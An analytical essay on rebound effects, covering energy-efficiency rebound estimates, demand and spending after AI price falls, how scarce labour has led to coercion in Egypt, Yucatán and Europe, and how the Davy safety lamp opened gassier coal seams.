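In 2007 Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender used data on American states from 1966 to 2001 to estimate how much further people drove when the fuel cost of a mile fell. They found a rebound of 4.5% in the short run and 22% in the long run. At the higher incomes of 1997 to 2001, both figures were about half as large. A 2017 study of a large sample of Dutch homes by Aydin, Kok and Brounen found a heating rebound of 27% among owners and 41% among tenants. Sorrell's 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre put direct rebound for both cars and heating in rich countries at 10% to 30%. *AI adoption induces divergent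 net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar long-run figure of about 32% for road transport.

These figures are far below 100% partly because energy is only a share of what people pay for a service. A driver also pays for the car and gives up time, so a 20% fall in fuel costs makes a journey much less than 20% cheaper. People also reach a point where they have enough. Once a house is warm, its occupants have little reason to heat it further. People who could not previously afford a warm house, however, may spend much of the saving on more heating.

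Economy-wide estimates are higher because they add indirect rebound and other responses. Firms with lower energy costs cut their prices and expand. Lower demand can also make fuel cheaper, which encourages others to use more. In the simulation studies that Sorrell reviewed in 2007, every rebound exceeded 37%, and some models produced backfire. In 2021 Paul Brockway and co-authors reviewed a larger body of evidence and concluded that economy-wide rebound may remove more than half of the expected savings. A 2022 statistical study by Berner, Bruns, Moneta and Stern estimated rebounds of 78% to 101% two years after efficiency gains in the United States and four European countries.

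These estimates are also less certain. Researchers can compare many drivers or homes, but they can't observe the same economy without the efficiency gain. Simulations depend on assumptions about how easily firms can replace labour and machinery with energy. Statistical studies have to separate the effect of efficiency gains from everything else that changes energy use, such as recessions and shifts between industries.

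In their 2016 review, *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner found little support for backfire and objected that many studies assume an efficiency gain that costs nothing. If a regulation makes cars more efficient but also more expensive, buyers have less money left for extra driving or other purchases. They also pointed out that extra warmth or travel benefits the people who get it, so a large rebound does not make an efficiency policy a failure.

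The strongest case for backfire resembles Jevons's. Sorrell considered backfire most likely when producers adopt a technology with many uses, such as the steam engine, and when the improvement comes early in the technology's spread. At that stage, energy makes up a large share of costs, and many possible uses are still too expensive. Most household appliances meet neither condition.

Hull and Sattath give a modern example from Bitcoin mining, in which computers earn a reward for solving otherwise useless puzzles. Some researchers propose replacing the puzzles with useful calculations to avoid wasting electricity. Suppose useful computing takes 1 unit of electricity and mining takes 0.25. Paying the mining reward for useful calculations subsidises computing and lowers its price for customers. With a starting elasticity of 3, the price falls by a sixth and computing use rises by half. Total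 electricity use then grows from 1.25 units to 1.5, even though the puzzles are gone. In this example, electricity use rises only if the starting elasticity is above 1.25. The estimates for cloud computing given earlier, from about 0.5 to 1.2, are all lower.

### Cheaper AI and three claims about demand

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap AI model that came close to the best American ones. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded that Jevons's paradox had struck again and that AI use would soar. Since then, people have cited Jevons for three claims that each need their own evidence: that cheaper AI leads to more AI use, to more spending on AI, and to more demand for human work.

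AI use has soared. Companies measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, about 330 times as many. Meanwhile, the price of reaching a fixed score on standard tests fell five- to tenfold a year. But the growth had other causes besides cheaper tokens. Models also became able to do more, and Google built them into products that many people use without paying for each token.

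The response to price alone looks much smaller. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied purchases through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models. Their preliminary estimate of the short-run price elasticity is just above 1, which they say leaves "limited scope" for a Jevons effect. If the elasticity were 1.1, a tenfold price cut would multiply token use by about 12.6 but raise spending by only 26%.

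Dubach uses the example of a bank that has budgeted $2 million for AI contract review to explain why spending may barely change. If the price falls to a tenth, the bank can review ten times as many contracts within that budget, but its manager would struggle to justify a larger budget for a cheaper service. The software company can then truthfully report a tenfold rise in use without earning any more.

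A short-run estimate cannot settle the matter, however, because Jevons was writing about changes that take decades. Such an estimate largely leaves out products that nobody has built yet. Dubach mentions AI agents that call a model hundreds of times for a single task, which are worthwhile only when each call costs very little. If such products spread, the long-run elasticity could be well above 1.

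Spending can also grow because customers buy better models. In a seminar at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), Fradkin reported that the average price customers paid per token had stayed fairly flat, even as the price of a given level of ability fell. In the 2026 journal version of the study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that this fall was roughly a thousandfold. They also report that the median ability score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. If the average price per token is flat, spending grows as fast as use. Much of that growth would then come from customers buying better models rather than more of the same thing at a lower price.

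Energy use need not follow spending either, because the energy needed for each task also changes. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, note that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019 despite efficiency gains. Growth outpaced the savings, but the increase does not measure rebound, since much of that growth might have happened without the efficiency gains.

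AI may also change energy use in the workplaces that adopt it. In a model of the United States by He and colleagues, AI reduces the energy needed per unit of activity in each sector by a share η and increases activity by a share ε. Energy use for existing activities rises if ε is greater than η/(1 − η), so a 20% cut in energy per unit backfires only if activity grows by more than 25%. Any new services that AI makes possible add to the total. The table gives the results for full adoption in quadrillion British thermal units, each equal to about 293 terawatt-hours.

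| Sector | Change in annual energy use |
|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | −0.22 |
| Industry | +1.25 |
| Commercial and industrial transport | +1.12 |
| All three | +2.16 (90% range: 0.52 to 4.12) |

The total increase is more than three times the electricity that American data centres used in 2023. But no AI-specific estimates of rebound exist for these sectors, so He and colleagues used figures from other technologies. They also assumed that demand responds about four times as strongly in industry as in commercial buildings. At the midpoints of the study's ranges, energy use rises by about 31% in the part of industry exposed to AI, which accounts for about a quarter of industrial energy use. If industry had the same demand response as commercial buildings, energy use in that part would fall by about 5%. The difference between the sectors therefore depends heavily on the assumed demand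 response, which nobody has yet measured for AI.

More AI use does not necessarily create more human work. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, considers what happens when checking documents and decisions by machine becomes very cheap. A firm that used to check 10% of its transactions might check all of them. If the machine sends doubtful cases to a person, the firm may need more reviewers than before. If the machine handles those cases itself, the number of checks can rise tenfold while the firm employs fewer people. Hill's argument is conceptual and presents no data.

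Radiology is the best-known case in which a forecast of job losses failed. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Ten years later, American regulators had cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, and hospitals were short of radiologists, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* Besides reading scans, radiologists compare the results with patients' histories and sign the reports. The article attributes the shortage partly to an ageing population, so the case shows that AI did not eliminate the job, but it does not show that AI increased demand for it.

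The record number of American software developers is better evidence for the optimistic view, because software output grew faster than output per developer. But a 2025 study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to employment in less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held up. An occupation can therefore keep growing while it becomes harder for young people to enter. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite the 16% fall as a 16% rise in unemployment, but the study counted jobs, and some workers may have found work elsewhere.

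## When rising demand for labour leads to more coercion

Enslaved cotton pickers in the American South could not turn extra demand for their work into higher pay or better jobs, as software developers can.

Suppose the machine in the two-step example has cut the cost of step A from 10 to 0.2, but no new workers are available yet for step B. Output cannot grow, so the price stays at 15, and the amount left for the five hours of step B rises from 5 to 14.8. Each hour is now worth almost three times as much. If workers can change employers, competition pushes their wage up towards this new value. If the employer can stop them from leaving, the employer keeps the increase and has a reason to pay for guards or lobby for laws that hold them in place.

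### Domar's hypothesis

The economist Evsey Domar proposed the best-known explanation of why scarce labour might lead to slavery or serfdom, a system that ties peasants to a lord's land. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969), a working paper later published in a journal as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), begins with Russia, where peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. In between, Moscow fought long wars and supported its soldiers by giving them estates. But it also conquered better land along the Volga, and peasants left the centre to farm it, so the soldiers had too few people to work their estates.

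Domar imagined a country where anyone can farm good land without paying for it. A landlord must then pay workers at least as much as they could produce on their own plots, which leaves no income for the landlord. Free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work therefore cannot all exist together, though any two can. The American North had free land and free farmers. Russia's rulers wanted a class of landowners while land was plentiful, so they took away the peasants' right to move.

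In Domar's account, scarce labour leads to serfdom only if the government sides with the landowners. Otherwise, free land leads to family farms. Domar admitted that the Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348, did not fit this account. It made labour much scarcer, yet serfdom did not return. Domar tentatively suggested that landowners were unlikely to press the government together, because those who had lost many peasants wanted peasants from other estates to be free to move to theirs, while those who had lost few wanted to stop them from leaving.

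Domar also concluded that theory alone cannot settle whether technical progress makes slavery less profitable. An owner who cares only about profit will free a slave if a free worker's extra output exceeds the extra cost of employing one. Technical progress can increase both, because it raises free workers' productivity and their wages. Domar cited Whitney's cotton gin as an invention that made slavery more profitable. He suggested that medieval England's move from crops to sheep, which needed fewer workers, may have had the opposite effect, though his figures on wool exports did not show sheep farming expanding after the Black Death.

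### How an employer chooses between wages and force

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) model how scarce labour can lead to either more force or less. An employer meets one worker and decides how much force, *g*, to prepare, including guards, confiscated identity papers and influence over the courts. The employer then offers a wage paid only if the work succeeds. A worker who refuses suffers the punishment *g* and then escapes to the outside option, *u*, which is what the worker could get elsewhere. A worker who accepts chooses an effort level, *a*, which is also the probability of success. A success produces *x* units of output, each sold at price *P*.

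The employer needs to offer only as much as the worker would get by refusing, which is *u* − *g*. The wage after a success is therefore

*w = k(a) + u − g*

where *k(a)* is the payment needed to bring about effort *a*, and rises with it. The employer's expected profit is

*a × (Px − u + g − k(a)) − the cost of force*

Each extra unit of force lowers the wage by one unit, but the employer pays that wage only when the work succeeds. An extra unit of force therefore saves half a unit on average if half of all attempts succeed, and 0.9 if nine in ten do. Because more effort makes success more likely, force is worth more to an employer who demands more effort, and an employer who can use force also profits from demanding more effort.

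A higher price makes each success more valuable, so the employer demands more effort and uses more force. A better outside option reduces both, even though one might expect employers to hire more guards when workers have somewhere better to go. In the model, a worker with better alternatives costs more for every success, so the employer demands less effort. The employer then pays the wage less often and so saves less by using force.

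When labour becomes scarce, output falls and its price rises, but wages elsewhere rise too. Employers use more force if the value of a worker's output, *Px*, rises by more than the worker's outside option, *u*, and less force if it rises by less. Suppose *Px* rises from 100 to 130. If *u* rises from 40 to 50, the gap between them grows from 60 to 80 and employers use more force, but if *u* rises to 80, the gap shrinks to 50 and they use less. The changes in *Px* and *u* are the direct effects of scarcity, before employers adjust effort and force.

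Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this condition to explain why serfdom declined in Western Europe after the Black Death but grew in Eastern Europe. Western peasants could escape to towns, but eastern towns were fewer and weaker, and western demand kept up the price of eastern farm products. The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not measure either effect.

Outside options also depend on what other employers do. A worker who runs away may be caught by another employer who uses force, so each employer's coercion makes it easier for others to coerce their own workers. The cost of force depends largely on the law, including whether slavery is legal. The law is fixed in the model, though in practice employers often get the state to coerce workers for them. Conning, in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, adds production technology and the initial ownership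 of land to the conditions that determine whether labour is free or forced.

### Egypt during the American Civil War

The American Civil War (1861–1865) cut off much of the world's cotton supply. Egypt, which grew high-quality cotton but was too small a producer to set the world price, quadrupled its output by the end of the war. *Trade, Slavery, and State Coercion of Labor* (Saleh, 2024) uses this boom to study how demand for labour affects coercion.

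Egypt had two systems of forced labour. Any landholder could buy slaves, most of whom traders brought from Sudan. Few slaves worked in farming before the boom. The ruling elite could also use soldiers to make local people work on its large estates. In 1848 about 1% of the rural workforce were slaves and 7% worked under state coercion.

Saleh digitised samples of about 80,000 people from each of the 1848 and 1868 censuses. If the cotton boom increased slavery, slaveholding should have grown most where the land suited cotton. Saleh therefore compared changes in slaveholding between high-yield and low-yield cotton districts, using the 25 rural districts that appear in both censuses. The comparison also allows for a grain boom during the Crimean War and the drafting of workers to dig the Suez Canal.

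The table shows how much more each outcome changed in a district at the upper quartile of cotton yield than in one at the lower quartile, where the yield was zero.

| Outcome | Additional change, 1848–1868 |
|---|---|
| Slaves per household | +0.19 |
| Free households owning slaves | +7 percentage points |
| Slaves per village headman's household | +3 |
| Household heads working as farm labourers | −13 percentage points |
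| Local people on each large estate | +61 |

The effects on slavery were very large relative to 1848, when there were only 0.05 slaves per household and 1% of free households owned any. Across rural Egypt, the number of slaves rose from about 40,000 to 145,000. Most of the additional slaves in cotton districts were males of working age, which suggests that they worked in the fields. Newly rich families wanting servants would probably have bought more women, as urban families did.

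Village headmen, the rural middle class, bought most of these slaves. They could not force Egyptians to work for them, and the elite's estates were leaving them fewer local labourers to hire. Headmen in cotton districts that already had more state coercion in 1848 bought more slaves during the boom. One group's use of force thus increased another group's demand for slaves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model has only one kind of employer, so it does not include this link.

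The evidence that state coercion grew is weaker. The sample contains only 29 large estates across both censuses, and the increase of 61 people per estate is not statistically significant in a test suited to small samples. Large estates' share of the rural population also fell, from 7% in 1848 to 3% in 1868. Saleh infers that they became fewer but larger. In 1848, many estates held peasants only until they had paid overdue taxes. By 1868, most of the estate population lived on land that the ruler, Khedive Ismail, had taken permanently, and estates in cotton districts had gained soldiers and guards. State coercion probably became harsher for those who remained under it, even though it affected a smaller share of the population.

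Free labourers did gain from the boom. The average daily wage for farm work, not adjusted for inflation, rose from 0.72 piasters in 1840–41 to 1.85 in 1873. Extra demand for labour can therefore raise wages for some workers while increasing coercion of others.

Only one usable census predates the boom, so Saleh could not check directly whether slavery was already growing faster in the cotton districts. The slaves' ages in the censuses suggest that it was not, but this inference assumes that owners bought every slave at age six. The timing and size of the effect make cotton the most likely cause.

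Under British pressure, Egypt agreed in 1877 to abolish slavery. Saleh expected the elite to replace freed slaves by coercing more Egyptians, but found no statistically significant change in state coercion or in the share of people working for wages. Wages rose, but this result is based on only a few provinces. Village headmen may have prevented a shift to state coercion, since they now had to compete with the elite for local workers. After 1877, members of parliament from cotton districts gave longer speeches against state coercion, but the effect is weak, and Egypt also had a debt default, an uprising and a British occupation in those years. State coercion lasted at least until the First World War.

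### British workers and eastern European serfs

British employers could also use the law to keep workers from leaving, even without slavery or serfdom. Until 1875, a worker who broke an employment contract committed a crime. Parliament extended criminal enforcement to new trades as industry grew (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2013, web appendix). *Coercive contract enforcement* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2013) used changes in the prices of industrial goods to identify periods of high labour demand, and found that prosecutions rose when demand did.

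British employers used the courts against workers who had already signed a contract, whereas in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model the threat comes before the worker accepts the job. In a boom, more of these workers could earn a higher wage elsewhere, so they had more reason to leave and employers had more reason to prosecute. Under such a law, better outside options can lead to more coercion.

The statistical result is fairly fragile. *Robustness Report on “Coercive Contract Enforcement”* (Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the original tables, but the finding held in only half of the additional checks. It weakened when these prosecutions were compared with those for other offences, and when the analysis allowed for events particular to each region and year. For a rough comparison, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and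 colleagues) found that 72% of statistically significant estimates in those fields remained significant in such checks.

Studies of serfdom test Domar's idea more directly, because they cover places where labour was scarce. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie examined 11,349 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, in 1757. Coercion was greater where there was more land per worker, though the effect was weaker where land was more plentiful. A comparison at a single date cannot easily show whether scarce labour led to coercion, since harsh treatment could also have driven peasants away.

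*Contagious coercion* (Raster, 2023) addressed this problem by studying plagues in Estonia. Outbreaks in 1605–6, 1657 and 1710–12 killed many more people in some places than in others, and local death rates were not clearly related to earlier conditions. The last outbreak killed an estimated 57% of the population. Using thousands of records of the work that serfs owed their lords, Raster found that coercion increased where more people had died. The increase was larger where serfs had fewer outside options. German-speaking landlords controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways, so survivors could gain little from the labour shortage. Each outbreak accompanied a war, which makes the effect of plague alone harder to isolate.

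Saleh cites a 2020 study of the British West Indies by Christian Dippel, Avner Greif and Daniel Trefler as evidence that trade booms increased the demand for coercion there. Raster cites the same study on how outside options can weaken or reverse the effect of scarce labour.

### A boom that began with machines

The closest parallel to the cotton gin comes from Yucatán in Mexico. American farmers had adopted mechanical reapers and needed twine to bind their grain. The twine came from the leaves of the henequen plant, and a machine invented in Yucatán, the rasper, stripped out the fibre. According to *Coercion, Culture and Debt Contracts* (Alston, Mattiace and Nonnenmacher, 2008), these two inventions started the henequen boom. Exports rose from less than 6 million kilograms in 1875 to 81 million in 1900. People still had to clear the land, plant, weed and cut the leaves, and this work lasted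 all year.

Many of them were debt peons, workers who could not legally leave an estate until they had repaid its owner. By one estimate, they numbered about 21,000 in 1880 and 125,000 in 1910. The reaper saved labour on American farms but helped create demand for bound labour in another country, an effect that an assessment limited to American farms would have missed.

Workers' alternatives to estate work worsened during the boom. Estates took over an estimated 134,000 hectares of village land in the three decades after 1878, so fewer families could support themselves. Men who lived on an estate avoided military service, so those who refused estate work risked conscription. Mexico's constitution prohibited debt peonage, but a Yucatán law of 1882 allowed the authorities to prosecute peons who left without paying their debts and to arrest landowners who hid them.

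Accounts differ on how far peonage amounted to slavery. In 1910 the American journalist John Kenneth Turner called it slavery. Alston and colleagues agree that the system favoured the owners, but argue that workers still made choices within it. Owners lent large sums that they never expected to recover, often when a worker married. In *Coercion, Culture, and Contracts* (2009), Alston, Mattiace and Nonnenmacher add that more productive workers had larger debts. Owners were therefore competing for good workers to some extent, but they did so with loans that made it harder to leave. In their 2008 paper, the three conclude that, with labour so scarce, workers would certainly have had more bargaining power under less coercive conditions.

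Revolutionary governors began to regulate estate labour in 1914. *The Organization of Hacienda Labor during the Mexican Revolution* (Mattiace and Nonnenmacher, 2014) reports that their first decree, a ban on debt peonage, immediately weakened the old system. Other historians have argued that the revolution had little immediate effect on henequen output, which would suggest that the industry could manage without bound labour.

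### When technology makes force less useful

Force works better for some tasks than for others. In an extension of the model, Acemoglu and Wolitzky let workers learn skills before the employer decides how much force to use. Skills useful only to the current employer make the worker more valuable to that employer, who responds with more force. Workers therefore have reason to avoid learning them, or even to damage the employer's equipment. Skills useful elsewhere improve the worker's outside option and reduce coercion.

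This would help to explain an observation by the economist Stefano Fenoaltea, who argued in 1984 that slavery was common in work that needed effort and rare in work that needed care. Some galleys, for example, used free crews because a better arrangement of the oars required skilled rowers. A machine that leaves only simple, exhausting work should therefore make coercion more attractive than one whose operators need skill and judgement. Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive this result from theory but do not test it on data.

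### What an assessor would need to know

To predict whether a new technology will increase coercion, an assessor would first need to know how it changes the value of the forced workers' output. If it makes the workers 1% more productive, and their number and effort stay the same, output rises by 1% and the price falls by about 1/ε%, where ε is the elasticity of demand. The value of each worker's output then changes by about (1 − 1/ε)%, rising if demand is elastic and falling if it is inelastic. If the machine instead takes over a neighbouring step in production, as the gin and the rasper did, an employer who cannot immediately find more workers gains at any elasticity, because less of the product's price goes towards that step.

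The assessor would also need to know where workers could go if they refused. In Egypt and Yucatán, employers reduced workers' alternatives during the boom, so a survey made beforehand would have overstated them. New technology can also reduce these alternatives if it removes free-labour jobs to which coerced workers might have escaped.

Finally, the assessor would need to find out what the law lets employers do in practice. Yucatán's peons had a constitutional right that local officials ignored. Estonian landowners abolished serfdom in 1816–19 but kept compulsory labour dues for decades, and former serfs' living standards fell. Where several kinds of force exist, as in Egypt, banning one may leave the others in place.

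Most of this evidence concerns trade booms and plagues, so applying it to technology requires an inference. An employer who can sell workers' output for more has the same reason to use force whether the cause is a foreign war or a new machine. But a machine also adds to supply, which tends to lower prices, and it can create jobs for free workers as well as destroy them. The historical studies therefore help predict whether coercion will rise or fall where all three conditions are known, but their estimates cannot be applied to a new technology. The Egyptian study measures the effect of a sudden price rise on 25 farming districts, whereas a machine may take decades to spread, giving workers, employers and governments more time to change the law.

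## The miners' safety lamp

British employers could also prosecute coal miners who left their jobs. *Disability and Work in the Coal Economy* (2024) describes the bond that miners in north-east England signed, usually for a year. Miners who left the pit without permission could go to prison, even if they left for fear of being killed. In 1816 mine owners in the region began to introduce a lamp designed to prevent explosions. It made many working places safer, but owners also used it to mine coal that had been too dangerous to reach. Employers could respond the same way when an AI system makes a dangerous task look manageable.

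### Firedamp and the gauze lamp

Firedamp is methane that seeps out of coal. According to Edwards's *The Miners' Safety Lamp*, it can explode when it makes up roughly 5% to 15% of the air. Miners' candles often set it off. Explosions wrecked the ventilation and left poisonous gases behind. *Coal Mines Inspection*, a nineteenth-century history of mine safety, reports that John Buddle, the leading mining engineer in the north of England, blamed these gases for three quarters of the deaths in explosions. In 1812 an explosion at Felling, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. A society was set up afterwards to prevent such accidents, and in 1815 it asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help.

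Where gas was plentiful, miners worked by the sparks from a steel wheel that an assistant turned against a flint. The sparks gave little light and could still ignite the gas. Owners abandoned some pits, and Smiles writes in *Lives of George and Robert Stephenson* that no more than a third of the coal could be worked in this way.

Davy surrounded the flame with fine wire gauze. Air and firedamp passed through the holes and burned inside, but the metal absorbed so much heat that the flame could not ignite the gas outside. The flame also changed shape and colour in firedamp, which warned the miner. *Safety Underground* (James, 2015) dates the first underground test of Davy's lamp to 9 January 1816. The engineer George Stephenson had independently tested his own safety lamp the previous October.

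Demand for coal was already growing, so owners could sell whatever the lamp let them reach. In *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* (1829), Buddle told the House of Lords that owners had opened new collieries and reopened old ones that they could not have worked without the lamp. These mines produced some of the best coal. Owners also sent miners back for the pillars of coal that held up the roof. This work took the miners into very gassy parts of the mine and made roof falls more likely.

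### Deaths before and after 1815

In June 1835 the House of Commons appointed a Select Committee on mine accidents. It found records of 447 deaths in the eighteen years before the lamp and 538 in the eighteen years after, a rise of 20%. The committee attributed the increase to higher output, larger workings and the opening of more "fiery" seams, which contained more firedamp.

An explosion at Wallsend killed 102 men and boys on 18 June, while the committee was sitting. They were working the Bensham seam, which was so gassy that the owners could mine it only with Davy lamps. An explosion at the same colliery in 1821 had killed 52. The coroner told the jury that it was not their business to decide whether mining the seam was wise.

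Buddle had already given the Lords a similar account. He said that the lamp had been available for slightly less than half of a 34-year period, and that the loss of life had been "nearly about the same" with and without it. *Coal Mines Inspection* reports that he testified deaths had increased, but the transcript does not support that.

The committee's 20% increase is also weak evidence. The difference is 91 deaths, one fewer than the Felling explosion caused, so the timing of a single disaster could account for it. Owners usually avoided any inquiry into deaths before 1814, and inquests became common only afterwards, so the earlier count probably missed more deaths than the later one.

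Both counts were probably far too low. Buddle put the workforce on the Tyne and Wear, the main mining district of Northumberland and Durham, at 21,000 in 1829. Even if all 538 deaths had occurred there, the rate would have been only 1.4 per 1,000 workers a year. In 1850 accidents killed 4.5 to 5 of every 1,000 British mineworkers, and mines were probably not three times safer in the 1820s.

Even if deaths rose by 20%, coal output could easily have risen more. Lancaster University's *The Industrial Revolution, coal mining, and the Felling Colliery Disaster* puts British output at 5.2 million tons in 1750 and 62.5 million in 1850, which implies average growth of about 2.5% a year. Output grew more slowly in the north-east, whose share of the British total fell from 30% around 1800 to 22% between 1830 and 1850, according to *Productivity, Mortality, and Technology in European and US Coal Mining,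 1800-1913* (2022). On these figures, the region produced about 36% more coal in the eighteen years after the lamp than in the eighteen years before. If deaths rose by 20%, deaths per ton fell by roughly a tenth.

James reports a much steeper fall in deaths per million tons in the north-east after 1815, following an equally steep rise. Part of that fall may be chance, because the years just before the lamp included the Felling disaster and almost any later period would look better. But *Productivity, Mortality, and Technology* also finds that safety improved more in the north-east than in any other British coalfield during the first half of the century, and attributes this to better control of gas.

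### Total deaths and deaths per ton

Total deaths can rise while deaths per ton fall. Suppose a coalfield produces a million tons of coal and 20 miners die there each year. The lamp halves the risk in the existing seams, and owners then use it to open gassier ones.

| Seams | Output (million tons) | Deaths per million tons | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old seams before the lamp | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Old seams with the lamp | 1 | 10 | 10 |
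| New seams with the lamp | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| All seams with the lamp | 2 | 17.5 | 35 |

Owners and inventors expected to save 10 lives a year, but 15 more miners die each year than before. By the formula used for energy savings, this is a rebound of 250%, even though fewer miners die per ton of coal. If output per miner is the same everywhere, the risk halves for miners in the old seams and rises by a quarter for those sent to the new seams, a difference the average does not show.

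French mines later had a milder version of the same divergence. In 1885 accidents killed 169 of about 100,000 French miners. Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, report that deaths had hardly changed by the turn of the century, although the workforce had grown by two thirds. The risk to each miner had therefore fallen by about 40%.

People expected the lamp to reduce the number of miners killed, so the way to judge whether it caused a reversal is to compare total deaths with the number who would have died without it. Deaths per ton measure the lives lost for the coal produced, and deaths per thousand miners measure the average danger of the job, so neither rate is enough to answer the question.

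More miners would have died as the industry grew, even without the lamp, but the deaths at Wallsend occurred in a seam that only the lamp made workable. Some of those victims might otherwise have died in another pit. The committee's totals combine deaths due to the industry's growth with deaths in seams the lamp opened, so we cannot tell from them how many deaths the lamp prevented or caused. Buddle's testimony makes it plausible that deaths in newly opened mines cancelled much of the lamp's benefit, but the evidence that they outweighed it is weak.

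### Why explosions continued

In 1816 a newspaper correspondent in Whitehaven, a mining town on the north-west coast, wrote that the lamp offered "absolute security to the miner". Over the next thirty years, firedamp explosions killed 137 people in the town's pits. These deaths refute the promise, but without a comparable figure for earlier years they do not show that explosions became more common.

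Some explosions happened because the lamp itself failed. A single broken wire or a draught could let the flame through the gauze. The Spectator's *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal Mines*, a review published in 1843, explains that the gauze was certain to work only when the air was still and the wire was cool. Davy knew that draughts were dangerous and had suggested a shield. Yet one witness who knew mines well told a parliamentary committee that he had never heard of the problem until Buddle mentioned it there.

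A Royal Commission later found that an unshielded Davy lamp became unsafe when air moved past it at more than six feet a second, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. In 1813 Buddle's ventilation system moved air at three feet a second. A miner walking against that current at three miles an hour would have exposed the lamp to air moving at more than seven feet a second. Stronger ventilation removed more gas but made the lamp less safe.

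The 1835 committee tested every known lamp, and only Upton and Roberts's passed. Five years later no mine in the north had adopted it. The lamp went out when a miner walked with it or lowered it suddenly. The South Shields committee, a group of local citizens who investigated mine accidents, feared that frustrated miners would try something more dangerous to keep it alight.

Davy's lamp was also dim. Most miners were paid by the amount of coal they cut, and owners fined miners for failing to separate poor coal from good, which was hard in bad light. Some therefore went back to naked flames. Their pay gave them a reason to take the risk, though Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions* blamed their ignorance and carelessness. The Engineer's *May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety* reports a suspicion at the time that the bad light itself indirectly caused many deaths.

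Finally, many mines had too little fresh air. The South Shields committee concluded that the industry had relied on lamps "beyond all reasonable bounds" while comparatively neglecting ventilation. One colliery ventilated more than 70 miles of passages through a single pit less than 14 feet across to save the cost of another shaft. The lamp may have made such savings easier to defend, but shafts were expensive and ventilation was already poor before 1815.

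### What people foresaw

Holmes (1816), in *A treatise on the coal mines of Durham and Northumberland*, predicted that the gauze would fail in daily use. He warned that a splinter of coal could pierce it. The lamp became too hot to touch within fifteen minutes, and soot nearly blocked the holes within half an hour. He thought the lamp might do well in a careful experiment, but that miners would handle it roughly. He also noted that Davy had not gone down the mines before starting work on the problem.

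These objections concerned the lamp's construction, not how owners would use it. Holmes expected a secure light to save many lives, but he also thought the existing system of mining could not be made safe unless Parliament intervened.

It is unclear whether anyone predicted in 1815 or 1816 that owners would open more dangerous seams. Miners on the Tyne and Wear complained in an 1825 pamphlet, *A Voice from the Coal Mines*, that the lamp encouraged owners to force them into more dangerous places. They were reporting something that had already happened, and they had an interest in making the owners look bad. But Buddle, who managed collieries for the owners, said much the same four years later, which makes the complaint more credible.

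The direction of the owners' response was nevertheless foreseeable. They knew that gas was keeping them from valuable coal, and the lamp let miners work near gas without removing it. Davy noted in *On the Safety Lamp for Preventing Explosions in Mines* that firedamp was most abundant and most dangerous in the deepest mines. The same book prints a letter from Whitehaven, where miners, within months of receiving the lamps, were using them "with great confidence and security" in tunnels unusually full of firedamp.

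People could easily have read this as good news. *A Few Words* (1842), a leaflet for miners from the Royal Commission on Children in the Mines, recalled that before the lamp, firedamp had been an "almost insurmountable obstacle" to many collieries. Access to gassy coal was one of the lamp's advantages and also the reason it could lead to more deaths.

Predicting whether total deaths would rise was much harder. An observer would have needed to know how often explosions would occur in seams that nobody had yet worked with the lamp, and how much coal the owners would take from those seams. Nobody had reliable figures even for existing mines. The timing was easier to predict, since owners could start using lamps in gassy workings almost at once.

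### Ventilation, inspection and second shafts

The 1835 committee proposed no new law because it thought mines differed too much for any general rule. In 1842 the South Shields committee recommended better ventilation, government inspection and a public register of mine plans. Two years later an explosion at Haswell, in County Durham, killed 95 men and boys. The government sent the scientists Michael Faraday and Charles Lyell, who recommended drawing firedamp out of mines through special conduits. James recounts that the expected cost caused a political row, and that the government presented their report to Parliament on a day when another controversy overshadowed it. In March 1845, 3,000 Durham miners petitioned Parliament about bad ventilation.

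Parliament introduced official inspection in 1850, 34 years after the lamp's first trial. An Act of 1860 required owners to supply enough air to make gas harmless under ordinary conditions. In 1862 part of a pumping engine fell into the only shaft at Hartley Colliery, trapping the miners below, and 204 died. Parliament soon made a second shaft compulsory, about twenty years after the South Shields committee had criticised mines that relied on one.

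Historians disagree about which measures did the most good. Oliver MacDonagh credited closer inspection. Murray and Silvestre reply that effective inspection began only in 1872, after the overall death rate in British mines had fallen by more than half. They give more weight to better fans, lamps and explosives. In their French and German data, deaths from firedamp explosions fell as the number of ventilation fans grew, but they had no comparable figures for Britain.

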